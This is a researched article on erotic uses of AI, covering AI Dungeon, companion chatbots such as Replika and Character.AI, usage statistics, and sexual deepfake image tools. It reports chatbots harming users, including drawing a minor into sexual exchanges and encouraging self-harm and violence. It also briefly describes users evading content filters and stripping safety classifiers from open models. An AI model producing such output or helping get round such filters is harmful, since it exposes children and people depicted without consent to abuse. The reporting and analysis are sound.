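Many players were angrier about privacy. Latitude planned to have staff read flagged stories, including ones players had never shared. A player called Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told WIRED that the community felt betrayed. Another player accepted the ban on sexual stories about minors but expected Latitude to keep widening it. Then someone revealed a security flaw, since fixed, that had made every story in the game publicly accessible. This person had downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April, including those behind the 31% figure. The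 game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks.

In May a player called Aurora examined the text Latitude had used to train its version of GPT-3. According to Branwen, the text was badly written and included rape, torture and child molestation. Latitude removed this material and trained a new model, but says it then found unsafe text in OpenAI's original training data too. Some players had therefore lost their accounts over passages the model had written. Latitude had a motive to share the blame with OpenAI, but the discovery about its own data came from outside the company and reflected badly on it.

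WIRED reported in May 2021 that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filter. Latitude stopped reading private stories that August and later changed its main AI supplier. By 2023 it was encrypting stories and said no human moderated unpublished ones.

### NovelAI and models at home

Some of the unhappy players had already found a replacement. The Utah Business reporter watched the chat server of NovelAI, a new writing service, grow from zero to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before there was anything to try. NovelAI opened to subscribers in June 2021. It used GPT-Neo, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, so OpenAI had no say in what people wrote with it.

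GPT-Neo had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. NovelAI's first customers accepted a much smaller model to get freedom and privacy. Their loss in quality may have been smaller than expected from the difference in size, since Branwen thought Latitude's extra training had seriously damaged GPT-3. In June 2021 Branwen advised people without direct access to GPT-3 to use GPT-J, a free 6-billion-parameter model, instead of AI Dungeon.

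Nobody has published a count of the players who left AI Dungeon for good. Joining a chat server is free, and some of the 6,000 who joined probably kept their AI Dungeon accounts.

A model of GPT-J's size could also run at home. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 12 gigabytes, small enough to fit on the best gaming graphics cards of 2021, while GPT-3 would have needed 350. A free program called KoboldAI let people play text adventures with such models on their own machines. Hobbyists had better models to choose from after early 2023, when Meta gave researchers a family of models called LLaMA and somebody leaked the files. They soon learned to store each parameter in four bits, a quarter of the usual space. This shrank the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to about 6.5 gigabytes, so it could run on an ordinary home computer.

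These users trained their own versions for role-play, in which a person and a model act out a scene in text. Erotic role-play was a large part of this, but people also wanted adventures, comedy and companionship.

### Did players discover step-by-step reasoning?

Admirers of these communities credit them with two technical discoveries. The first is that a language model solves more problems if it writes out its steps before it answers. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, after a paper that Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published in January 2022.

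A model like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a user asks for 23 × 17 and the model answers at once, it has to do the whole multiplication with that small amount of computation. If it first writes that 23 × 10 is 230 and 23 × 7 is 161, it can use that text as working memory and only has to add the two numbers.

Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020 and attributes it to early users of AI Dungeon and of OpenAI's own service. They found that GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems, but could often solve them if they set up a conversation in which a fictional character worked through the problem. In the best-known case, the character was Holo, a wolf girl from a Japanese animated series. Branwen's page also gives a simple model of why smaller steps help. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole answer is right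 only 59% of the time, but at 99% per step this rises to 95%.

According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of an April 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, the players were on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for obscene jokes. One of them reasoned that a model built from human language would answer sensibly only if people talked to it like a person. So the technique came out of role-play, though sex had nothing to do with how it worked.

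Zach Robertson reached a related idea that summer and described it on the forum LessWrong in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. Robertson used AI Dungeon to ask GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers in two steps. He then had one copy of the game pick out the next number while another kept a running total. This worked, with some errors in larger sums. A commenter suggested that examples like this impress people partly because the human's share of the work is hard to see. Another commenter tried the same opening question and got a useless reply. Robertson broke the problem into parts and passed the results along himself, which is a lesser achievement than getting a model to reason through it alone.

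The players were about 18 months ahead of Google, and Branwen recorded their finding on his GPT-3 page well before 2022. But their evidence was a handful of striking examples, many from anonymous posters, and nobody knows how many failed attempts went unreported. Wei and colleagues gave models several worked examples and measured the effect on standard tests. Google's largest model solved 57% of a set of school maths problems this way, compared with 18% when the examples showed only answers.

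Wei and colleagues traced their method to research on models that explain their answers and on learning from examples in a prompt. Some of that research was older than AI Dungeon, but it involved training models to write out their steps rather than asking them to. Branwen writes that academic groups "rediscovered" the technique and offers no evidence that they took it from players. The players therefore have a good claim to have used the prompt first, but there is little evidence that they influenced the reasoning models that AI companies now sell. Robertson, by then a doctoral student at Stanford, had largely forgotten his post when the article's author asked about it.

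### How kaiokendev lengthened a model's memory

The other discovery concerns the context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once. LLaMA's was 2,048, or roughly 1,500 English words. In a long role-play the opening scene soon falls outside the window, and the model may get a character's name wrong or contradict what has just happened between two lovers. In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev described a way to extend LLaMA's window to 8,192 tokens, developed while training SuperHOT, a role-play model intended mainly for sexually explicit fiction.

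LLaMA encodes word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates the numbers that represent each token through angles that grow with the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles indicates how far apart they are. EleutherAI, the volunteer group that built GPT-Neo and GPT-J, helped to popularise the method. If a model is trained only on positions up to 2,048, position 3,000 produces angles that were not in its training, and its comparisons there can be very inaccurate.

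Kaiokendev's solution was to squeeze the longer text into the range that the model already knew. If the old window has length *L* and the new one *L′*, a token at position *m* gets a new position:

*m′* = *m* × *L* / *L′*

Dividing every position by four extends the model's context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The token at position 3,000 moves to 750, and the one at 8,000 to 2,000. The token at 3,001 moves to 750.25, a position that never occurred in training, but its angle lies between the angles for 750 and 751, which did occur, so the model handles it far better than 3,001. The drawback is that tokens four places apart are now only one position apart, and the model needs a little more training to adjust to the closer spacing.

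Researchers at Meta published the same method that month in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023). They tested it on LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters and windows of up to 32,768 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. These are their results for the smallest LLaMA on a collection of books.

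| Version of the model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Further training on longer text, positions unchanged | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 |
| Position interpolation | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 |

The original model predicts very poorly on text longer than its context window. Ordinary further training prevents this failure, but the model's predictions still get worse as the text gets longer, so it makes little use of the extra words. With interpolation, the model predicts better and needs only 1,000 training steps instead of 10,000. Even without further training, interpolation kept perplexity below 20 at 8,192 tokens. The researchers also proved an upper bound on the error in the comparisons that is about 600 times smaller between familiar positions than beyond them.

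In this case the researchers acknowledged the hobbyist. Chen and colleagues write that they learned of kaiokendev's "concurrent blogpost" just before releasing their paper, and that other hobbyists had already adopted the method. By then they had trained many large models, using up to 128 specialised processors at a time, so they must have had the idea before they heard of the post. Kaiokendev published days before Meta, which contributed larger tests and the theory.

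Even without SuperHOT, Meta's paper would have made the method public within the month. Meta's researchers wanted longer windows for summarising documents and holding long conversations, and their paper does not mention role-play. Kaiokendev's post gave hobbyists the method sooner, and they kept working on it. Another hobbyist, bloc97, soon posted a variant that squeezes the slow rotations more than the fast ones, which lets a model handle longer text with no further training. Later academic work on context windows cites both hobbyists alongside Meta.

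### Role-play communities by 2026

By 2026 hobbyist role-players were using much larger models than those of 2021, and many no longer ran them at home. SillyTavern, a popular free program, stores a character's personality and opening scene in a file called a character card and sends it to the user's chosen model, which can be a small one on the user's computer or a large one rented over the internet. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for a normal graphics card even at four bits each.

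Renting access to a model brings back part of the problem that drove players away from AI Dungeon, because another company handles the text and may store or reject it. If that happens, users can usually move their characters to a competitor that offers the same model, whereas in 2021 only OpenAI could supply GPT-3.

Other role-players use commercial chatbots and try to get their requests past the filters by rewording them. Branwen described AI Dungeon's players as early "prompt hackers" for this kind of experimenting. Companies change their filters in response, and some users move to open-weight models that hobbyists have retrained to refuse fewer requests.

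Usage figures come mostly from hosted services, and people who run a model at home are hard to count because no company sees their conversations. Nor does anyone monitor those conversations for sexual stories about children. OpenAI could detect such stories in 2021 because all of AI Dungeon's GPT-3 text passed through its computers.

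## Companion chatbots and the measured share of erotic use

Hobbyist role-players had to choose a language model and often set up software before they could start a story. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations, are much easier to use. The user opens an app, names a character and starts talking. Some people use them for erotic role-play.

Replika, one of the first successful companion apps, came from the San Francisco company Luka in 2017. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, originally wanted to bring back a friend who had died. By early 2023 it had 2 million users and 250,000 paying subscribers, according to Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*

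### Sex as a paid feature

Users could chat with Replika for free, but they needed a $69.99 annual subscription to make the chatbot their romantic partner. The Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* reports that subscribing also unlocked sexting, and that some people complained of chatbots that were too forward or became abusive. If every subscriber paid the annual price, Luka, Replika's maker, took in about $17.5 million a year.

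People who worked on Replika disagree about how much of this money came from sex. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual role-play once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda denied luring users with promises of sex, but said the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures and experimented with sending users "hot selfies". Both accounts may be biased, because Rodichev had left to run another chatbot company and Kuyda had a brand to protect.

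New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* reports that most subscribers chose a romantic relationship. Romance was probably a reason for many subscriptions, but some subscribers may have wanted affection more than sex, and the fee also paid for extras such as voice calls.

### The Italian order and the removal

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) lists the reasons. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but did not check their age. It did not block users who told the chatbot they were children, and gave them clearly unsuitable replies. The Garante also pointed out that a child in Italy cannot legally make the kind of contract that would justify collecting so much personal data.

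Within days, Replika stopped erotic role-play for users everywhere. Kuyda said this had nothing to do with the Italian order or with pressure from investors. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe the change as a response to the order, and the timing makes this plausible. But the order applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to remove sexual content for adults.

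Luka had not warned its users. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a chatbot called Lily Rose and considered himself married to her. In early February, she began to answer his advances with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Butterworth told Tong that Lily Rose was "a shell of her former self". Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

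On 24 March, Kuyda announced that only users who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. The next day she said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had done so (Inquirer Technology, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, 2023). The low share is poor evidence of weak demand, because users had had less than a day to hear about the offer.

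The Italian case continued for two more years. In May 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine for Luka and said that Replika's age checks were still deficient (press release, *AI*).

### How users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues examined users' attachment to companion chatbots in five studies. In the first, 101 people from Replika forums rated themselves closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In the second, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn losing various things forever. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

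Both groups came from forums for Replika enthusiasts, so they were probably more attached than the average user. The third study used the removal as a natural experiment. The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums with "replika" in their names and compared those written before and after 3 February 2023.

| Posts in Replika forums | 1 January–2 February | 3–28 February |
|---|---|---|
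| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems, in total | 4 | 63 |
| Posts mentioning a refund, in total | 3 | 321 |

Negative posts rose sixfold while total posts rose fourfold, so the negative share grew from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no similar change in early 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the change. They also read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad. Sixty expressed sadness about changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether.

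The evidence on mental health is weaker. Even after the removal, fewer than 1% of posts contained phrases such as "I want to die", and angry or distressed users had more reason to post than happy ones.

The other two studies were experiments, and neither mentioned sex. In one, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. They rated their mourning at 8 out of 100 if the update left their companion unchanged and 51 if it made the companion cold, or 39 if the company then offered to bring back the old version. In the last study, 302 users imagined technical improvements. The rating was 21 for better language skills and 40 for a companion that could now love 600 other users at the same time.

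Users therefore seem to have mourned a familiar personality as well as a sexual feature. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes research that found similar reactions to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, which did not take away a sexual service. A later study of 30 disruptions to companion chatbots found immediate increases in anxiety, grief and suicidal language on Reddit. These strong reactions show how much a companion can matter to its user, but not how many people wanted sex from one.

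### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by the former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, lets users design and share chatbots. Its website received 65 million visits in January 2023, up from fewer than 10,000 several months earlier. Tong reports that the site that sent it the most visitors was for people with a sexual fetish about being eaten. This suggests early sexual interest but does not show how much there was, because many visitors to any popular site arrive directly or from a search engine.

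Tong also reports that Character.AI raised more than $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion soon after removing pornographic content. The company replied that it had never supported such content. Many large investors avoid pornography because it could damage their reputations, so a company seeking their money has a reason to filter sexual content even if its users want it.

Filters did not keep children away from sexual conversations. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, saying the chatbots had drawn him into romantic and sexual exchanges. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company announced new measures against sexual dialogue with minors on the day she sued.

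Two Texas families also sued, over children aged 11 and 17. They said a chatbot had encouraged one child to hurt himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

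By then, Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company announced the change on 29 October 2025 and limited minors to two hours of chat a day before ending their access by 25 November. Minors could still use characters to make videos and stories. The company also introduced a system to estimate or check users' ages.

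SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the ban affected about 2 million of 20 million users. The number of minors may have been higher, since children often lie about their age online. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not considered what suddenly losing access might do to dependent users. Replika's experience suggests her concern was reasonable.

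Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026) mentions the lawsuits, and *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that the company had significant trouble earning revenue.

### Too much sex or too little

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what people wanted from Character.AI. It draws on the descriptions of 5.76 million chatbots, collected between April and August 2025, just before the ban on minors. It analyses 1,468 of the most popular chatbots and a random sample of 1,000, along with 2,078 Reddit posts by users.

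The descriptions of 63% of the popular chatbots set up an intimate relationship with the user, compared with 51% in the random sample. Only 5% of the popular chatbots were clearly not intimate, and the rest could be either. Among popular chatbots with a stated gender, 87% included a male character, although popular culture usually pictures an artificial girlfriend. About a quarter of the popular chatbots gave one side power over the other, typically by making the character the user's boss or captor, and 8% involved organised crime.

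"Intimate" covers husbands, boyfriends and secret crushes, so the 63% does not measure erotic use. The researchers read what creators wrote to set up each chatbot but had no access to the conversations that followed.

Their Reddit posts deal with sex more directly. Some users complained that chatbots turned sexual unprompted, even when playing a parent. One user posted a warning with a screenshot of a chatbot describing sexual coercion. But Kieserman and colleagues found it "far more common" for users to complain of too little sexual behaviour. The filters could stop a reply halfway through, and one user said they blocked even cuddling and kissing. Other users shared advice on getting around the filters.

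The researchers published no counts for the two kinds of complaint. The comparison may also exaggerate the demand for sex, because a filter annoys people every time it interrupts them, while someone upset by an unwanted advance may leave without complaining. Still, so many complaints about the filters are hard to explain unless a substantial group of users wanted more explicit role-play.

Some of these users were probably children. A fifth of the popular chatbots had a school setting, and posters mentioned missing classes and homework. Among the popular chatbots with a stated age, 21% included a character aged 13 to 17. Adults also write stories about school, so these figures don't measure the share of users who were minors. The likely presence of minors made the complaints harder for a company to act on, because a looser filter would have exposed them to more sexual content unless the company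 could reliably identify them.

### Companion-chatbot laws

New York's law, in force since November 2025, was the first in the United States to deal specifically with AI companions. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They must also tell users that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law has no rules on sexual content.

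California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

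The California rule has two gaps. It does not mention written sexual role-play, which Garcia had complained about, and it applies only when the operator knows the user's age. An operator that never asks for users' ages may therefore have fewer duties than one that does. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter national bill that would bar minors from companion chatbots.

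Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required companion chatbots that can produce sexual conversations to check that users are adults. The regulator, eSafety, warns that young people could encounter unsuitable material on Character.AI because anyone can create a chatbot there.

### The reported shares

No one has measured sexual use across all chatbots. The available figures come from public test sites, companies' own records and online forums.

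Two datasets come from websites that let people try models for free. For *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million. *The Washington Post* later sorted a sample of these by subject. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), Zeng, Hasan and He analysed 777,453 English conversations from a 2023 demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models.

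Three sets of figures come from companies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) looked for emotional conversations among about 4.5 million. *State of AI* (2025), from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, is based on the number of tokens processed.

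*Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) studied 5,504 Reddit posts from communities for users of companion chatbots. Three language models sorted the posts by subject, and 970 were mainly about the writer's relationship with a chatbot.

| Source | Unit counted | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–24 | Conversations | Sexual subjects | About 7% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2023 data | Users' messages | Flagged as sexual by software | 2.6% |
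| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Messages | Games and role-play of any kind | 0.4% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations | Romantic or sexual role-play | Under 0.1% |
| OpenRouter, 2025 | Tokens on open-weight models | Role-play of any kind | 52% |
| Fabes, 2026 | Reddit posts about the writer's relationship with a chatbot | Mainly sexual | 7.5% |
| Kuki, 2023 company figure | Messages | Sexual or romantic | 25% |

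Kuki is a chatbot from the company Iconiq. Its figure comes from Tong and covers more than a billion messages.

### Why the shares differ

Some of the variation comes from who used each service. WildChat required no account, which suited people who wanted to make sexual requests anonymously. Visitors to Chatbot Arena were often testing what a model would refuse, and Zeng and colleagues warn that their rates reflect this kind of testing, not chatbot use in general. They also found that models with few restrictions attracted users who were explicit from their first message, so a service's reputation affects its figures by drawing people who already want explicit content.

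The measured share of erotic use also depends heavily on whether it is counted by users or by messages. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and 20 of them use it for erotic role-play. Each of the 20 sends 200 erotic role-play messages a week, while every other user sends 20 messages about other things. Erotic role-play then accounts for 2% of users but about 17% of messages.

Counting tokens increases the share again. A language model usually processes the earlier conversation again for each reply, so each message in a long story uses many tokens. If role-play messages average 10,000 tokens and other messages average 1,000, those same 20 people account for 67% of the tokens. Role-players could therefore be a small minority of OpenRouter's users despite the 52% figure.

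Role-play is not always sexual. OpenRouter's software classified about 15% of role-play tokens as "adult" and most of the rest as role-playing games. At that rate, adult role-play made up about 8% of the tokens on open-weight models, which handled roughly a third of the service's traffic. The real share may be higher, because the software could classify a sex scene in a fantasy adventure as a game.

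The ChatGPT figures have the opposite problem because the study had no separate category for sex. Sexual requests could also have been counted under fiction (1.4% of messages) or relationships and personal reflection (1.9%). Most messages in all three categories were surely not sexual, but even if every one had been, the total would be 3.7%.

A company's rules can also reduce the sexual use it measures. OpenAI restricted erotic content throughout its study period, which ended before the company announced plans for an adult mode. The study left out deleted conversations and banned accounts, both of which probably contained more sexual material than average. Anthropic prohibits sexual role-play and trains Claude to discourage it. Its figure of under 0.1% reflects use of Claude under those rules and is almost no guide to how many people would want sexual role-play elsewhere. Restrictions do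 not always keep the figure so low. Iconiq designed Kuki to deflect sexual advances and still reported 25%.

Fabes measured what people write about in public, which may differ from what they do in private. Some forums prohibit explicit posts. Each post could have only one main subject, so a post about companionship that also described sex counted as companionship. The search terms included "soulmate" and "I love" but no sexual words. Fabes also excluded 1,166 posts from the official forum of Janitor AI, a service popular for erotic role-play, because official forums contain many announcements and support threads.

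These choices probably lowered the sexual share, but calculating it from relationship posts alone raised it. The 73 mainly sexual posts were 7.5% of the posts about relationships, but only 2.9% of the 2,500 posts in which people discussed their own chatbot. Fabes also cites a 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, in which only 6% of more than 3,300 posts about romantic AI companions described intimacy in positive terms. That figure covers affection as well as sex, so it does not measure the sexual share alone.

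The measured share of erotic use falls from WildChat in 2023 to ChatGPT in 2025, as Coopersmith's pattern predicts, but the figures come from different services, whose different users and rules may explain the drop. The most useful comparison would follow one service for several years, as the search-engine studies did for the web.

### How far sex drove adoption

Erotic use probably mattered most to companion apps. Replika charged for romance when few other consumer chatbots earned much, and a former executive says sexual content helped sell subscriptions. Tong wrote in 2023 that sex was helping to drive early adoption of some apps, as it had with earlier technologies. This is plausible for Replika, although nobody has published how many subscribers joined for sex.

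A companion service could grow without officially allowing explicit content, as Character.AI did. It had filters by early 2023 and still had 20 million users in late 2025, most of whom evidently found it worth using without uncensored sexual content. But some users got around the filters, and romance remained the most common theme of its popular chatbots, so sexual interest may have contributed to its growth.

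There is little sign that sex drove the adoption of general chatbots. ChatGPT restricted sexual content from the start and still reached an estimated 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Replika had 2 million after more than five years. People mainly used ChatGPT for practical advice, information and writing, and its growth did not depend on companion apps to bring in the first customers or lower equipment prices.

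ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even the 0.4% devoted to games and role-play came to roughly 10 million a day. If one in ten of those was sexual, ChatGPT received about a million sexual messages a day, despite rules meant to prevent most of them.

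## Sexual deepfakes and image generators

A sexual conversation with a chatbot usually involves only the user, but a sexual image can depict someone else, who may never have agreed to appear in it and may not know it exists. Earlier media also carried images of people who had not consented, including the abuse videos on Pornhub, but somebody had to film those people first. An image generator can produce a sexual picture of someone who has only posed for ordinary photographs. Such pictures are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means real or generated sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person depicted. Johnson's argument that society should value pornographers as explorers of new media is weakest here, because the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the technology.

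### From Reddit to DeepNude

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Neither the actresses nor the performers had consented. Samantha Cole reported on the videos that December for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, and the user's name became the general word for realistic AI-made pictures, video or audio of real people. A Reddit group devoted to the videos had about 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018.

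People clearly used deepfakes for sexual content early on. In 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornographic. Deeptrace had a commercial interest in the problem because it sold detection software, and it could count only public videos. But even with a large error, pornography would still be the main use. There is less evidence that this demand funded the technology, since hobbyists gave the software away and much of the underlying research came from universities and large companies.

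DeepNude, released in June 2019, was an early attempt to sell software for making sexual deepfakes. It turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and it worked only on women. A version without a large watermark cost $50. About a day after Motherboard described the program, its anonymous creator withdrew it and said that the world was not ready, but copies were already circulating. The next year Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, found a similar service on the messaging app Telegram. Users of that service had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

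### Filtering the training data

Large AI companies had to decide how to handle sexual images before they released image generators. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. It had tried to prevent sexual output by removing sexual and violent pictures from the model's training data.

OpenAI described the process that June. It trained a classifier on a few hundred labelled pictures, had people check the least certain classifications, and trained it again. It also searched for pictures that resembled ones the classifier had missed. OpenAI chose to remove too much rather than too little, because it is easier to train a model on something new later than to remove what it has already learned.

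The filter cut the number of captions containing the word "woman" by 14% and the number containing "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up about 48% of their combined total afterward. OpenAI found that a model trained on the filtered data produced more pictures of men and fewer of women. To explain the imbalance, it suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, that the classifier may have been more likely to label a picture of a woman as sexual, or both.

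OpenAI corrected the balance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. If a filter removes 14% of one group, each remaining picture has to count about 1.16 times to restore the group's original influence, compared with 1.06 times for a group that lost 6%. OpenAI estimated the weights with a second classifier, trained to distinguish the filtered collection from the original. Afterwards, the two words were within about 1% of their original frequencies.

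### Stable Diffusion's filter and the protest over version 2.0

Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model's training data included nudity, and a separate filter checked each finished picture. The filter turned the picture into a list of numbers, compared it with similar lists for 17 concepts, and returned a black image if any match was too close.

Stability AI did not publish the names of the concepts. Javier Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich worked them out and reported that all 17 concerned sex, so the filter ignored violence and gore. The filter's main weakness was that Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, so people ran both on their own computers and were free to remove the filter.

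Stability AI moved the control into the model with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. A classifier had scored the training images from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to be unsafe, and the company discarded those above 0.1 before retraining the model. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, told users that it was unsafe for an open model to be able to depict both children and sex, because it could combine them.

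Many users protested that the company had crippled the model. Some wanted nudes, but others were unhappy that version 2.0 was worse at imitating celebrities and living artists. This was mainly because it used a different component to interpret descriptions. The strict threshold had also excluded many harmless pictures of people, so the model drew bodies badly. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, which had been trained further with a looser threshold of 0.98. Many hobbyists kept using version 1.5.

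The protest is good evidence that sexual images mattered to users of Stable Diffusion, but image generation as a whole did not depend on them. Midjourney, one of the most popular generators of 2022, banned nudity. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, the company said more than 130 million people used it in the first week. The trend that week was to redraw family photographs in the style of Japanese animation.

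### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

Thiel could not legally collect and view such pictures, so he started with links that LAION's own classifier had rated as probably unsafe. He then used services that compare a picture's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. This method misses images that no authority has catalogued, and many links had stopped working by 2023, so the true number was probably higher.

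Even 3,226 links are only about one in 1.8 million on the list, so it is hard to say how much these pictures changed what Stable Diffusion could produce. Mostaque's worry about combining innocent and sexual pictures did not depend on them. But each picture recorded the abuse of a real child, and anyone who had downloaded the whole collection possessed illegal material without knowing it. LAION withdrew the list and published a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

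Developers now generally combine several controls. In April 2024 OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and others agreed to check training data for abuse images and to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual material. Companies that run a model on their own computers usually also screen the user's request and the finished picture. Stability AI began with a filter that users could remove. In July 2025 it banned sexually explicit uses of its technology, but it cannot enforce the ban on copies of older models that people already have.

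### Civitai and add-on models

Hobbyists shared altered versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, an American website that opened in November 2022. Most of these were small add-ons rather than complete models. An image model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. The usual kind of add-on, a low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a table *W* alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner tables:

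*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain only 16,000, so the file that stores them is small and easy to share. Many add-ons teach a model a drawing style or the look of a cartoon character, and others teach it the appearance of a real person.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable deepfake model variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

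The count is based on the files' descriptions. Hawkins found that many indicated an intent to produce non-consensual intimate images, but the descriptions are not evidence of how many people did so, and some downloaders presumably wanted non-sexual images.

Yiluo Wei and colleagues collected 87,000 models and 2 million images from Civitai in 2024 to study abusive uses. The following year, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich analysed more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from the site. They found that sexual content had grown disproportionately and that many models imitated real people. This growth runs against Coopersmith's pattern, in which the sexual share falls as a medium grows. Civitai may be an exception because mainstream generators banned sexual images, which sent people who wanted them elsewhere. Researchers at Stanford and Indiana University examined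 the site's "bounties", in which users offered rewards for models or pictures. Most requests were for animated content. About 90% of the requests for deepfakes concerned women.

Civitai allowed sexual images and allowed models of real people, but it prohibited combining the two. This was hard to enforce once someone had downloaded a model. In the spring of 2025 its card processor demanded changes, and Civitai banned several extreme categories of content. The processor was not satisfied and stopped card payments in May. Civitai said it had refused to remove all adult content, and it urged members to buy credits or annual subscriptions before the deadline. It later turned to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency.

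That same month Civitai banned all models and images of real people, whether sexual or not, citing new laws and payment pressure. Users could still make sexual pictures of invented characters, but not innocent portraits of actors. The rule was blunt, but it addressed consent better than the processor's general objection to adult content did. But in July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

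### Grok's permissive image tools

Most large companies kept nudity out of their image generators. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead marketed its permissiveness. In August 2025 it gave its chatbot Grok a "spicy" mode for pictures and short videos. A reporter for *The Verge* soon got a topless video of Taylor Swift from it without requesting nudity.

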